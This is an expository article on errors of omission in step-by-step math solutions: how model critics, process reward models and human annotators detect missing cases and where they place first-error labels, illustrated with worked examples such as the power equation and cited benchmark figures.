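# Missing cases and errors of omission in step-by-step critique of reasoning

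## Background: step-by-step solutions, critics and errors that leave no wrong line

A step-by-step solution is a written answer to a problem, usually a mathematical one, divided into numbered steps. Each step states a claim or carries out a calculation, and later steps depend on earlier ones. Language models now write many such solutions, and other language models grade them, often by judging one step at a time. This works tolerably when a solution contains a wrong line but badly when it omits a case, because the error is then something missing from the text.

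Someone has to choose where each step of a solution begins and ends, and every later judgement about a step depends on that choice. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, collected 3,400 model-written solutions and had experts mark the earliest error in each. Some models had broken their text into fragments, while others had put several moves in one paragraph. The researchers therefore removed the line breaks, had another language model insert new ones at logical points, and discarded any solution whose final answer changed in the process. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, a benchmark of 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems, instead told the models to mark each step as they wrote, which gave about nine steps per solution.

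### Critics and process reward models

A critic is a language model prompted or trained to judge a solution and state what is wrong with it. Often it has no special training. Zheng and colleagues gave general-purpose models a problem and its numbered solution and asked for a first-error label, which is the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if no step is wrong. The models reasoned in writing before answering. One problem asks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 with cos n° = cos 568°, and the third step of the solution states that cos θ = cos(180° − θ). QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, tried θ = 30°, found that the two sides had opposite signs, and identified that step as the earliest error.

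A process reward model gives each step a score and no explanation. The evaluator picks a threshold, counts every step below it as wrong, and takes the first such step as the first error. The meaning of the score depends on the training labels. Math-Shepherd, one of the process reward models that Zheng and colleagues tested, learned from estimates of how likely each step was to lead to the correct final answer. Pandit and colleagues object that such a score measures whether a step could lead to the correct answer, not whether the step itself is correct.

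Human evaluators want this output mainly because marking by hand is slow. A solution in Hard2Verify took 90 minutes to grade on average and another 63 to review, and the longest took four hours. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, give the expense of human checking as the reason for automating it. Marking is also hard. ProcessBench's annotators had doctoral-level training and only had to find errors, but they hesitated when they were unsure how to solve the problem, until Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. The team still discarded about 30% of the solutions being checked because too few annotators agreed on them. A critique that points to a step and gives a reason helps because a person can check a specific claim instead of searching the whole solution for errors. Zheng and colleagues cite Saunders and colleagues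 (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024), whose trained critics helped human evaluators in this way. Developers also use critics and process reward models without human involvement to reward models during training, where experts could not read every attempt.

Relying on such help carries a risk that has been measured in medicine. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants without decision support missed a prescribing problem in 49.1% of scenarios. They missed it in 8.3% when the system correctly alerted them, and in 77.8% when it wrongly gave no alert, which was worse than with no system at all. We can only guess whether people who mark proofs behave the same way, but a critic that misses forgotten cases may make its user less alert to them.

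### The power equation

For concreteness, take the following problem: find all real x with

$$(x^2-5x+5)^{(x^2-9x+20)}=1.$$

Call it the power equation. Here is a solution in four steps.

1. A power equals 1 if its base is 1 or its exponent is 0.
2. The base is 1 when x² − 5x + 4 = 0, which gives x = 1 and x = 4.
3. The exponent is 0 when x² − 9x + 20 = 0, which gives x = 4 and x = 5.
4. So the solutions are x = 1, 4 and 5.

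The answer is wrong. A power also equals 1 when its base is −1 and its exponent is an even integer. The base is −1 when x² − 5x + 6 = 0, that is, at x = 2 and x = 3, and the exponent there is 6 and 2. The equation has five real solutions:

| x | Base | Exponent | In the four-step solution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 | yes |
| 2 | −1 | 6 | no |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | no |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | yes |

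Steps 1 to 3 are nevertheless true. (One could object to step 1 because 0⁰ is a doubtful case, but the base is 1 at x = 4 and 5 at x = 5, so that case doesn't arise here.) Step 1 gives two ways for a power to equal 1, but step 4 turns this "if" into "only if" by assuming there are no other ways, which no step has claimed or shown.

People do make this mistake. The power equation is a school problem with x shifted by one, and Underground Mathematics, a free teaching site, publishes a solution to the original that covers all three cases and finds 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. In NRICH's *Powerful Quadratics*, the hint for the same problem warns that "There are more than three solutions"; the four-step solution finds only three. The teachers' notes to NRICH's *Mega quadratic equations*, a set of similar problems, mention exponent 0 and base 1 as likely starting points for some students, but not base −1.

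A similar equation, with the same base but the exponent x² + 4x − 60, led to the same error. In *Solving Higher Degree Power = 2*, a forum thread that Brown opened, a reader counted two solutions from the base and two from the exponent and asked where a fifth could come from. A poster then graphed the equation by several methods, and none of them showed x = 2 as a root. In both this equation and the power equation, the base x² − 5x + 5 is negative for x between about 1.38 and 3.62. A negative number raised to a fractional power is generally not a real number, so the curve is almost entirely missing over that interval, and plotting software skips the solutions at 2 and 3 because they are isolated points. A reviewer who checks the four-step solution against a plot may well be wrongly reassured.

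When the base is −1, the solver must also check that the exponent is even. SATHEE's *Theory Of Equations Ques 11* reproduces this related equation as a 2016 entrance-exam question that asks for the sum of the solutions. Both x = 2 and x = 3 make the base −1, but x = 2 gives an exponent of −48 and x = 3 gives −39, so only x = 2 is a solution and the sum is 3. A candidate who remembers the base −1 case but skips the parity check gets 6, which is one of the answer options.

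### Errors of omission and errors of commission

An error of commission is a flaw in something the solution says, such as a wrong calculation or a false claim like cos θ = cos(180° − θ). An error of omission is the absence of something the solution needed, such as the case of base −1 in the power equation. Both terms are also used well outside mathematics. In discussing everyday tasks, the review *Mild cognitive impairment history and current procedures in low- and middle-income countries* distinguishes performing a step incorrectly from not performing it.

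A practical way to tell them apart is to try to quote the error. With the cosine identity, a reviewer can underline one sentence and refute it with one number. The solution to the power equation has no such sentence. Step 4 comes closest, since it is false as a statement about the equation, and a careful critic can object that it does not follow from the earlier steps. But it is an accurate summary of steps 2 and 3, and rereading it does not bring base −1 to mind. To explain the error, the reviewer has to supply an idea that is missing from the text. A process reward model trained in the manner of Math-Shepherd seems to be in an even worse position. A solver who has reached step 3 can still remember base −1 and finish correctly, so steps 1 to 3 may score well, and only step 4 rules out a correct finish.

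Not every omission in a solution is an error. Any readable proof skips things, and the definition covers only what is "needed", which competent people disagree about. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a proof that states the definition of a positive semi-definite kernel and inverts quantities that could be zero under that definition. The human expert accepted the proof because kernels used in that field typically have strictly positive diagonal entries. The checking agent applied the stated definition and called the proof flawed. Both judgments are defensible, so a benchmark has to choose which one to count as correct.

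*LeanSide* (2026), which presents a system that checks ordinary-language proofs with the proof assistant Lean, reports an expert review of 137 proofs from its user studies. The experts judged 56 proofs fully correct, found at least one wrong step in 57, and judged 24 incomplete although every step was correct. Errors of omission therefore accounted for 24 of the 81 flawed proofs, or 30%, if we count only proofs with no wrong step. The sample covers one set of users and one set of problems, so 30% is not a reliable estimate for proofs in general.

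ProcessBench cannot provide a second figure because Zheng and colleagues did not ask annotators to record the type of each error, though they list "completeness errors", meaning missing conditions, constraints or justifications, among the things that make a step wrong. They also dropped solutions with a wrong final answer in which annotators had found no wrong step. These made up under 1% of the total, mostly on olympiad-level problems, and at least some may have been pure omissions.

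### Catch rate, false-alarm rate and balanced F1

A critic's catch rate is the share of flawed solutions that it flags as wrong, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound solutions that it flags as wrong. In Hard2Verify, GPT-5 flagged 93.67% of the flawed solutions, which works out to 148 of 158, and 14.29% of the sound ones, or 6 of 42.

Neither number means much alone, since a critic that flags everything has a perfect catch rate. Balanced F1 combines them. It is the harmonic mean of the catch rate C and the share of sound items accepted A, where A is 100% minus the false-alarm rate:

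$$\text{balanced F1}=\frac{2\,C\,A}{C+A}.$$

For GPT-5, the harmonic mean is 2 × 93.67 × 85.71 / (93.67 + 85.71), or about 89.5. This mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs, so a critic that flags nothing or flags everything scores 0, whereas an ordinary average (called balanced accuracy) would give it 50. Zheng and colleagues call the harmonic mean "F1", but the F1 in most machine-learning papers is a different measure that uses precision, the share of flags that are right.

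In ProcessBench the critic's task is also harder, because it must identify the wrong step as well as notice that there is an error. The best process reward model averaged 56.5 across the four problem sets, compared with 87.9 for OpenAI's o1-mini working as a critic. On a similar task in Hard2Verify, the best process reward model scored 37.28 and GPT-5 scored 69.72. All these models date from 2024 and 2025.

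Two critics with nearly the same balanced F1 can make opposite errors, so comparing them also requires their separate rates on sound and flawed solutions. On whole solutions in Hard2Verify, Llama-3.3-70B accepted 97.62% of the sound ones but caught only 16.46% of the flawed ones, for a balanced F1 of 28.16. Skywork-PRM-7B, a process reward model, caught 95.89% of the flawed ones but accepted only 17.65% of the sound ones, for a balanced F1 of 29.81. It probably rejected so many solutions partly because a single low-scoring step marks the whole solution as flawed.

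A critic can also score well without detecting any omissions. Suppose a critic catches every proof with a wrong step, raises no false alarms and never detects that a proof is incomplete. On the 137 proofs from LeanSide's user studies, it would catch 57 of the 81 flawed proofs (70%) and none of the 24 incomplete ones, and its balanced F1 would be about 83.

Papers mostly report these quantities as rates of true and false positives and negatives, but they differ on which outcome counts as "positive". Pandit and colleagues call a correct step that the critic accepts a true positive, so their true negative rate is the catch rate. Naik and colleagues call a flawed proof that the critic accepts a "false negative", so their positive outcome is finding a flaw. Recent papers use both conventions. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* uses the convention of Naik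 and colleagues. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) uses that of Pandit and colleagues, at least in its test of a grader that compares final answers with a key.

| Work | Flawed item accepted | Sound item rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Pandit and colleagues | false positive | false negative |
| *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* | false positive | false negative |
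| Naik and colleagues | false negative | false positive |
| *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* | false negative | false positive |

Confusing the two definitions of a false negative can reverse a finding. Naik and colleagues report that the false negative rate of small open models is on average 13.3 percentage points higher than that of frontier models, while the false positive rates differ by only 1.1 points. They count an accepted flawed proof as a false negative, so their result means that the small models let more flawed proofs through. A reader using Hard2Verify's definitions would conclude instead that the small models reject more sound proofs.

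## How to recognize an omission: five kinds, with worked examples

To notice that something is missing from a solution, a reviewer has to know what a complete one would contain. It helps to think of this as a set of obligations, which are the things a solution must establish to be complete, such as a case it has to treat or a condition that a theorem requires. The five kinds of omission below overlap a little. In the power equation, for instance, base −1 is both an untreated case and a source of overlooked solutions. Being able to state the obligation matters more than which name the reviewer gives the error.

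### Incomplete cases

An author who splits a proof into cases must make sure that the cases together cover everything the claim covers. Suppose the claim is that 3 divides n³ − n for every integer n, and the proof reads:

1. If n = 3k, then n³ − n = 27k³ − 3k = 3(9k³ − k).
2. If n = 3k + 1, then n³ − n = 27k³ + 27k² + 6k = 3(9k³ + 9k² + 2k).
3. So 3 divides n³ − n for every integer n.

Both calculations are right and the claim is true, but no line covers 2, 5, 8 or any other number of the form 3k + 2. A reader can find this gap by picking a value, say n = 5, and looking for the line that covers it. Testing the claim itself on values of n won't reveal the gap, because the claim holds for all of them.

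Leaving out n = 3k + 2 is an error even though that case also works, giving n³ − n = 3(9k³ + 18k² + 11k + 2). Checking only n = 3k and n = 3k + 1 would also "prove" that 3 always divides n² − n, which is a multiple of 3 in both of those cases but equals 2 when n = 2.

The quick test is to find the line where the split begins, write out the full list of possibilities, and tick off the ones that the author treats. Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, recorded a mathematician doing something similar. The argument in front of him opened by assuming that n² is odd, and he said "I'm looking down to see, are they gonna come back?" Only after finding the even case further down did he go on reading. (The argument turned out to be invalid for other reasons, so this is a first check and no more.)

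Experts may not always do this unprompted. Seven of Weber's eight mathematicians checked an argument's structure before its individual lines, and several described skimming the whole argument first. Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, recorded the eye movements of 12 other mathematicians and saw no such skim. On average, they first looked at the last line halfway through their reading time, even on a proof with two separate cases. The two findings don't flatly contradict each other, since a reader can check assumptions without jumping to the end. But a reviewer should probably make the case check a deliberate step.

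Sometimes an earlier line makes a short list of cases complete. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* (2021), an interview study, used a proof that if n² + 1 is a prime greater than 5, then n ends in 0, 4 or 6. The proof considers only the last digits 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, which is enough because its opening lines show that n is even.

### Boundary and degenerate values

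A claim about a range of values has to hold at the ends of the range and at any value where the object changes type. One example is the claim that ax² + 2x + 1 = 0 has two real solutions exactly when a < 1. The usual argument is that the discriminant, 4 − 4a, is positive exactly when a < 1. But at a = 0 the equation becomes 2x + 1 = 0, which is linear and has only one solution, x = −1/2. The correct condition is a < 1 and a ≠ 0.

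The solver correctly handled the visible boundary, a = 1, where the equation is (x + 1)² = 0. That has a single solution, so the claim rightly excludes a = 1. The other exception occurs only at a = 0, and trying nearby values doesn't reveal it. At a = 0.001 there are still two solutions, near −0.5 and −1999.5, and the second grows without bound in magnitude as a shrinks toward 0. A reviewer who samples values at random will almost never try exactly 0.

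So the reviewer should substitute the exact special values: 0, 1, the ends of every interval, two variables set equal, and the smallest n allowed. For each theorem the solution relies on, they should also ask where its condition fails. The discriminant rule requires a ≠ 0, and checking that condition is enough to find the error here.

Hypotheses that look unnecessary often exclude a value for which a step fails. In the proof about n² + 1, the author rules out a last digit of 2 by showing that n² + 1 is then a multiple of 5 and so not prime. But 5 is itself a prime multiple of 5, and n² + 1 equals 5 when n = 2. The words "greater than 5" in the claim exclude this case. Without them, every line of algebra would still be correct, but the theorem would be false.

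### Unchecked division

Before dividing by an expression, a solver must show that it can't be zero or treat the zero case separately. Dividing x² = 3x by x gives x = 3 and loses x = 0. Factoring instead, to get x(x − 3) = 0, keeps both solutions.

A reviewer can circle every divisor and cancelled factor, set each one to zero, and substitute the resulting values into the original equation. Cancelled factors are easier to overlook than written fractions. For example, take sin 2x = sin x for 0 ≤ x < 2π. Writing the left side as 2 sin x cos x and cancelling sin x leaves cos x = 1/2, so x = π/3 or 5π/3. Setting sin x = 0 gives x = 0 or π, which also satisfy the original equation but were lost in the cancellation.

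In an inequality, the sign of the divisor also matters. Dividing x² > 3x by x gives x > 3, which is right for positive x. For negative x, dividing reverses the inequality and gives x < 3, so every negative number is a solution. A solver who stops at x > 3 misses all of these, and checking x = 0 would not reveal the omission.

An unexplained division can also be harmless. Dividing x³ + x = 5x² + 5 by x² + 1 gives x = 5 and loses no real solutions, because x² + 1 is never zero for real x. If the problem allowed complex numbers, the same division would lose i and −i.

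### Improper "without loss of generality"

An author who writes "without loss of generality" treats one case and asserts that all the others reduce to it, a claim that needs proof. Proof assistants require that proof, but on paper authors usually leave it out.

Consider the claim that, for all real a, b and c,

$$a^2b+b^2c+c^2a\;\ge\;ab^2+bc^2+ca^2.$$

The proof begins "without loss of generality, a ≥ b ≥ c". The left side minus the right side equals (a − b)(b − c)(a − c), and all three factors are nonnegative under that ordering. The algebra is correct, but the claim is false, because at (a, b, c) = (1, 2, 3) the left side is 23 and the right side is 25.

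The error arises because the inequality has only cyclic symmetry. Replacing a by b, b by c and c by a leaves each side unchanged, so we can rename the variables in a cycle until a is the largest. Swapping only a and b turns the left side into the right side, which reverses the inequality. We can therefore assume that a is the largest, but nothing about the order of b and c. If a ≥ c ≥ b, the factor b − c is negative or zero, and the inequality fails whenever the three numbers are all different. This happens in three of the six possible orderings.

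The quick test is to swap two variables in the claim and see whether the claim stays the same. If it does for every pair, as with a² + b² + c² ≥ ab + bc + ca, the author may assume a full ordering. If only the cyclic renaming works, the reviewer should try numbers in the order the author left out.

The same slip can occur in a proof of something true. For nonnegative a, b and c, the inequality a³ + b³ + c³ ≥ a²b + b²c + c²a always holds, and the difference between its sides is

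$$(a^2-c^2)(a-b)+(b^2-c^2)(b-c).$$

If a proof assumes a ≥ b ≥ c, both terms are clearly nonnegative, but the case a ≥ c ≥ b is missing. The second term can be rewritten as (b − c)²(b + c), which is never negative, and the first is nonnegative whenever a is the largest. Assuming only that a is the largest therefore completes the proof without further calculation, whereas the false inequality cannot be repaired this way.

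### Overlooked solutions

When a problem asks for all solutions, the solver has to show that each listed value works and that no other value does.

Suppose the problem is to find all positive integers x < y with xʸ = yˣ. A solver notices that 2⁴ = 4² = 16 and answers (2, 4). That is the right answer, and the solver has shown that it works, but has given no reason why there should be no other pair. One way to supply it is to rewrite the equation as

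$$\frac{\ln x}{x}=\frac{\ln y}{y}.$$

The function ln t / t rises until t = e, about 2.718, and falls afterwards, so two different numbers can share a value only if the smaller is below e, which leaves x = 1 and x = 2. If x = 1, the equation forces y = 1, which is not larger than x. If x = 2, y must be greater than e, where the function is strictly falling, so y = 4 is the only possibility. The short solution omits this step of ruling out other pairs, which is nearly all of the proof.

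The opposite omission leaves in false solutions. Squaring √(x + 2) = x gives x² − x − 2 = 0, so x = 2 or x = −1. Substituting −1 into the original equation gives 1 = −1, which is false. Squaring lost no solutions, but the solver omitted the check that would have ruled out −1.

A reviewer can check both that each listed solution is correct and that none is missing. Substituting each value back quickly checks the first. For the second, the reviewer looks for the sentence that rules out all other values. If the argument is a series of deductions, the reviewer asks at each step whether a true solution could fail to satisfy the next line. In the four-step solution to the power equation, the solutions with base −1 are lost at step 1.

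### When an omission counts as an error

The reviewer should first supply the missing piece. If it changes the answer or makes the claim false, the solution is wrong under any standard of rigor. A single number is enough to show the error in the quadratic (a = 0), in x² = 3x (x = 0), and in the false inequality.

In other cases, such as n³ − n and xʸ = yˣ, the final answer is correct but the author has left a true claim unproved. Whether to call this an error depends on what the problem asked for. If the task was only to find the pair, a grader who compares final answers will reasonably accept (2, 4). But if the task was to prove that the pair is unique, almost all of the proof is missing. Annotators for a benchmark that includes both kinds of task need instructions on which rule applies to each.

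An omission is trivial if the intended reader can fill the gap at once, usually by a method already on the page. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, one proof shows that some run of 100 consecutive integers contains no primes, using the numbers from 101! + 2 to 101! + 101. The proof shows that 2 divides the first number and 3 divides the second, then covers the other 98 in one sentence beginning "Similarly". The omission is trivial because every j from 2 to 101 is a factor of 101! and therefore divides 101! + j. Without that sentence, the proof would cover only 2 of the 100 numbers.

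The proof about n³ − n can be treated the same way. If the author had written "the case n = 3k + 2 is similar", most readers would probably have accepted it. Without that line, a reader can't tell whether the author checked the case or never thought of it. Even with it, a reviewer would have to do the missing calculation before calling the case trivial, because the same line would be false for n² − n.

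Whether a gap is acceptable also depends on context. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* cites Weber and Czocher (2019), who found mathematicians less tolerant of a gap in a proof meant to establish a new result rigorously than in one written for recreation in an expository journal. They also found that it mattered whether the intended reader could bridge the gap.

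### How mathematicians judge gaps

The evidence suggests that trained mathematicians agree well about which statements are false but much less about which gaps are acceptable, so a benchmark may not be able to simply adopt their verdicts on gaps.

Weber asked eight research-active mathematicians, none of them a number theorist, to think aloud while judging up to eight arguments. Four of these were supposedly written by students in an introductory proof course, and all four claimed to show that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. One argument went, in effect, "n² = 3x, so n · n = 3x, thus 3 divides n." The last step needs the fact that a prime dividing a product must divide one of its factors, which the argument omits. The omission matters because if we replace 3 with 4, which is not prime, the same steps "prove" that 4 divides n whenever 4 divides n², which is false when n = 2.

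All eight mathematicians saw which fact would fill the gap, but they disagreed about whether the student could take it for granted. Two called the argument valid, five called it invalid, and one declined to decide. One of the five reasoned that the student could not use the fact about primes, because the exercise would be pointless if the class had already proved it. The one who declined wanted to know whether the student had seen the theorem.

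Inglis and Alcock asked 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates to judge whether the same four arguments and two others were valid. The votes from both studies are below, with "valid" votes first.

| Argument | Weber's 8 mathematicians | 12 mathematicians | 18 undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd and even cases, with false algebra | 0–8 | 0–12 | 9–9 |
| Contradiction, with cases 3k + 1 and 3k + 2 | 7–1 | 7–5 | 11–7 |
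| Short argument that omits the fact about primes | 2–5, one undecided | 5–7 | 4–14 |
| Argument that assumes its conclusion | 0–8 | 0–12 | 11–7 |
| Integral of 1/x, obtained as a limit | not used | 6–6 | 11–7 |
| Infinitely many primes of the form 4k + 1, with a false claim | 0–8 | 0–12 | 8–10 |

The mathematicians in both studies unanimously rejected the three arguments with clear mistakes. On the others, the 12 mathematicians split almost evenly. The groups are small, so the exact splits mean little, and not every vote for "invalid" was about a gap. For example, the complaint Inglis and Alcock quote about the contradiction proof was that its author had the right ingredients in the wrong order. But one mathematician said the integral argument was probably valid, with "a lot of assumptions sort of hidden under the hood there".

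Some mathematicians may have missed a problem that others saw, which would explain such a split, and in that case pointing it out should change their minds. Or they may have seen the same things and applied different standards. *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) reports a rough test of this, in which 109 research-active mathematicians judged one purported proof from undergraduate calculus. Opinion again divided substantially, and applied mathematicians accepted the proof more often than pure mathematicians did. The researchers then showed participants who had accepted it a reason that other mathematicians had given for rejecting it, and most did not change their verdict.

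This favors different standards over oversight as the explanation, though people also tend to defend a judgment they have already given. Those who rejected the proof were more confident than those who accepted it, which may mean that some people accepted it without much consideration.

Who wrote the proof also seems to matter. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* used complete and shortened versions of three short proofs. The cuts were mostly small, such as leaving a new variable undefined. Nine mathematicians at one American university first read the shortened versions as a colleague's lecture material, and most accepted them. Five said the gaps were not much of a problem, and one thought it good that students would have to work out the reason themselves. When the interviewers then presented the same texts as student work and asked for a mark out of ten,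 the mathematicians became more critical. One would have accepted a shortened proof from a student in real analysis but was less convinced by it from a beginner. Everyone judged the proofs as a colleague's work first, so some of the added criticism may come from being asked to look again.

Mathematicians also fill gaps without recording it. Weber counted 225 occasions when a participant read a claim that could be judged. On 122 of them the participant accepted the claim without comment, and on 77 the participant was unsure at first and then worked out a reason. Only 15 of those 77 reasons were proper proofs. Another 33 were informal arguments, and 19 relied on examples, two of them on a single example. A reader who does this while grading may credit the author with a reason the reader supplied. A reviewer would be wise to write down each reason they had to add, then decide whether the author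 should have given it.

Mathematicians can disagree about gaps and still agree on what a proof is. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) found that they broadly agree on what people should say when asked what mathematicians mean by proof. Weber and Czocher also found substantial agreement on a task similar to the one with 109 mathematicians, with disagreement only about unusual proofs, such as computer-aided or diagrammatic ones. How often mathematicians disagree therefore seems to depend heavily on which arguments researchers choose. But they don't disagree only over classroom examples. Greiffenhagen, who interviewed 95 editors of mathematics journals and collected more than 100 referee reports and other letters, reports that peer review can also produce disputes over whether a proof has substantial gaps.

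Anyone who labels solutions should therefore state in advance who the intended reader is and which theorems an author may use without proof. Two annotators who disagree about the argument with n · n = 3x may both understand it perfectly, and asking a third would only show which preference is more common.

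## Where to put the label when a case is missing

In most collections of graded solutions, annotators mark an error by entering a step number. This works for a wrong calculation, which is on a particular line, but annotators need a rule for assigning an omission to a line. Without one, two annotators can agree that omitting the case of base −1 is a serious error in the four-step solution to the power equation and still enter different step numbers. The rules vary between datasets, and some datasets leave the choice to the annotator.

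### How first-error labels developed

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, gave annotators a school word problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to identify the first step with a "major mistake". This meant a step that states something incorrect, or one that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. The researchers labelled all earlier steps correct, and that step and all later ones incorrect. This yielded 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

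The second half of that definition fits omissions badly, because a solver who forgets a case usually has to add something but has nothing to undo.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, worked on a much larger scale at OpenAI. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 model-written solutions, and labelers rated each step positive, neutral or negative. In the second phase of the project, which supplied about 95% of the labels, a labeler stopped at the first negative step. The team gave two reasons. They wanted a fair comparison between training on step labels and training on whole-solution labels. If labelers stop at the first mistake, both kinds of label reveal that a flawed solution contains an error, and the step labels add only its location. Stopping there also kept the labeling cost similar, because without an answer key,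 deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to finding its first mistake. (This last claim is less convincing for omissions, since a reader can be sure that a solution is incomplete without being able to name a first mistake.)

A sample record that OpenAI published with the dataset shows the method working well on an error that clearly belongs to one step. The problem asks for the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The third of the solution's 16 steps factors 200,000 as 2⁹ · 5⁴, which equals 320,000. The labeler rated that step −1, and the 13 steps after it have no labels.

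OpenAI also released its instructions to labelers, and those for the second phase cover missing cases. A labeler who reaches the final answer without finding a mistake should check whether the solution is complete and mark that last step bad if it isn't. In one example, the solver factors x² + x = 0 as x(x + 1) = 0, writes that if x is not 0 then x + 1 = 0, and answers x = −1. The first two steps are acceptable because they state nothing false, but the answer is bad because the solver never considered x = 0.

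ProcessBench, from December 2024, turned the first-error label into a test for critics. Zheng and colleagues stopped at the earliest error because the correctness of later steps becomes debatable. If a solver finds x = 2 when x should be 3, the next few steps may follow the rules of algebra while using the wrong value, and annotators could reasonably call them right or wrong. This is a good reason to stop after a miscalculation, but it hardly applies to the power equation, where steps 2 and 3 are true whether or not the solver remembers base −1.

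Zheng and colleagues count "completeness errors" only if they "affect the solution's validity". Their definition doesn't specify which step to label, and they encouraged annotators to rely on their own expertise.

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human annotator with the proof assistant Lean. A language model writes each step of a proof in both ordinary language and Lean's formal language. If Lean rejects a formal step and a second model judges the fault to be mathematical, that step and every later one count as incorrect. "Missing cases or side conditions" is one of six classes of mathematical error. According to the paper, its labels can differ from ProcessBench's when a step is true but inadequately justified, because ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects validity.

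Differences in labeling convention may affect what a critic learns. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained the same small model on PRM800K and, separately, on their own data. The version trained on PRM800K scored higher on ProcessBench (83.0 against 74.9) and lower on the other four benchmarks, including the researchers' own (60.3 against 74.7). The two training sets also differ in subject matter and difficulty, so the labeling convention is only one possible explanation.

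### Why nothing is wrong until the conclusion

If we cut the solution to the power equation off after step 1, 2, or 3, a solver could still add the case of base −1 and correctly list five solutions. A prefix is the opening steps of a solution, up to any chosen point. When the only flaw is a missing case, every prefix that stops before the conclusion is sound and can still be extended to a complete solution. The error appears only when the solver presents the list as complete.

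*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* gives this idea a formal version. The 2024 paper *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* defines step correctness by two axioms:

- If every step of a solution is correct, its final answer is right.
- If any step is incorrect, its final answer is wrong.

A step is therefore correct if at least one correct solution contains it and the steps before it. Steps 1 to 3 of the power equation pass this test, but step 4 fails because no correct solution ends with only 1, 4 and 5 as its answers.

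The definition cannot label an omission when the final answer is right, because the second axiom then counts every step as correct. For example, a solver who answers (2, 4) to xʸ = yˣ without ruling out other pairs gets no error label. The second axiom is also unrealistic in general. Among solutions with the right final answer, Zheng and colleagues' annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, the hardest set.

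Process reward models should likewise give steps 1 to 3 high scores, because they judge each step from the problem and the solution up to that step (*Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, 2025). Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores to score the whole solution, so here a low score on step 4 would have to bring the product down by itself. A critic that reads the whole solution first can judge better, because it can see how the solver later uses step 1.

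Step 1, "A power equals 1 if its base is 1 or its exponent is 0," is ambiguous. Taken literally, it is true. But people often write "if" when they mean "if and only if", and this solver went on to treat the two conditions as the full list. An annotator who reads step 1 as "if and only if" can refute it with (−1)² = 1 and will mark step 1 as the first error. An annotator who reads it literally will mark step 4. Nobody should mark step 2 or 3, because both are true on either reading. With the literal reading, the annotator judges only what the solver wrote, while the other reading places the error where the solver's thinking probably went wrong.

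A reasonable rule of thumb is to mark the earliest line that claims more than the solver has established. Here is where that puts the label in the earlier examples:

| Flawed solution | Earliest line that claims too much |
|---|---|
| 3 divides n³ − n, with n = 3k + 2 missing | the conclusion, "for every integer n" |
| ax² + 2x + 1 = 0 has two real solutions exactly when a < 1 | the line that applies the discriminant rule without requiring a ≠ 0 |
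| x² = 3x, so x = 3 | the division by x |
| The false cyclic inequality | "without loss of generality, a ≥ b ≥ c" |
| xʸ = yˣ, answered with (2, 4) | the answer, if the solver presents it as the only pair |

Unchecked divisions and improper appeals to symmetry therefore have a natural line to label, and annotators will probably agree on it. For untreated cases and overlooked solutions, the label tends to fall on the last line. A small change of wording can move the label, though. If the solver of x² = 3x writes "if x is not 0, then x = 3", that line is true, and the error moves to the final answer, as in OpenAI's example.

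### When careful annotators choose different steps

For a flawed solution, ProcessBench gives credit only when the critic picks the exact step the annotators labeled. Suppose a critic explains that the solver forgot base −1 and picks step 4. It gets full credit if the annotators labeled step 4, but if they labeled step 1, it gets none, the same as a critic that found no error.

A test set might contain many flawed solutions like this one, half of them labeled at step 1 and half at step 4, plus some sound solutions. A critic that finds every omission, always names the last step and never raises a false alarm would get credit for 50% of the flawed solutions. Its balanced F1 would be 2 × 50 × 100 / 150, or about 67, and it would lose all the missing points because of the labeling convention.

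Adding annotators doesn't necessarily help. Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three annotators and added up to two more until three agreed. If the only candidates are step 1 and step 4, at least three of five annotators must agree, so the solution always stays in the benchmark. When opinion is evenly divided between the two steps, the label depends on which annotators happened to receive the solution.

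If some annotators also consider the solution acceptable, votes can split 2–2–1, and the solution is out. For illustration, suppose that 45% of annotators would choose step 1, 45% step 4, and 10% would find no error. The chance that no option gets three of five votes is

$$30\,(a^2b^2c+a^2bc^2+ab^2c^2)\approx 0.18,\qquad a=b=0.45,\; c=0.10.$$

The benchmark would lose about 18% of solutions with a missing case. It would lose almost none with a plain miscalculation, because annotators agree on which line is wrong. The published discard rate doesn't separate error types, but omissions are probably more common among the discarded solutions than among those that remain.

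Annotators agreed less often on flawed solutions than on sound ones. Among the Omni-MATH solutions that stayed in ProcessBench, the first three annotators all agreed on 80.1% of the sound ones and 47.8% of the flawed ones. On grade-school problems the figures were 95.9% and 66.7%. These percentages cover every kind of error, not only missing cases, and it is harder to agree on one step out of eight or nine than to agree that nothing is wrong.

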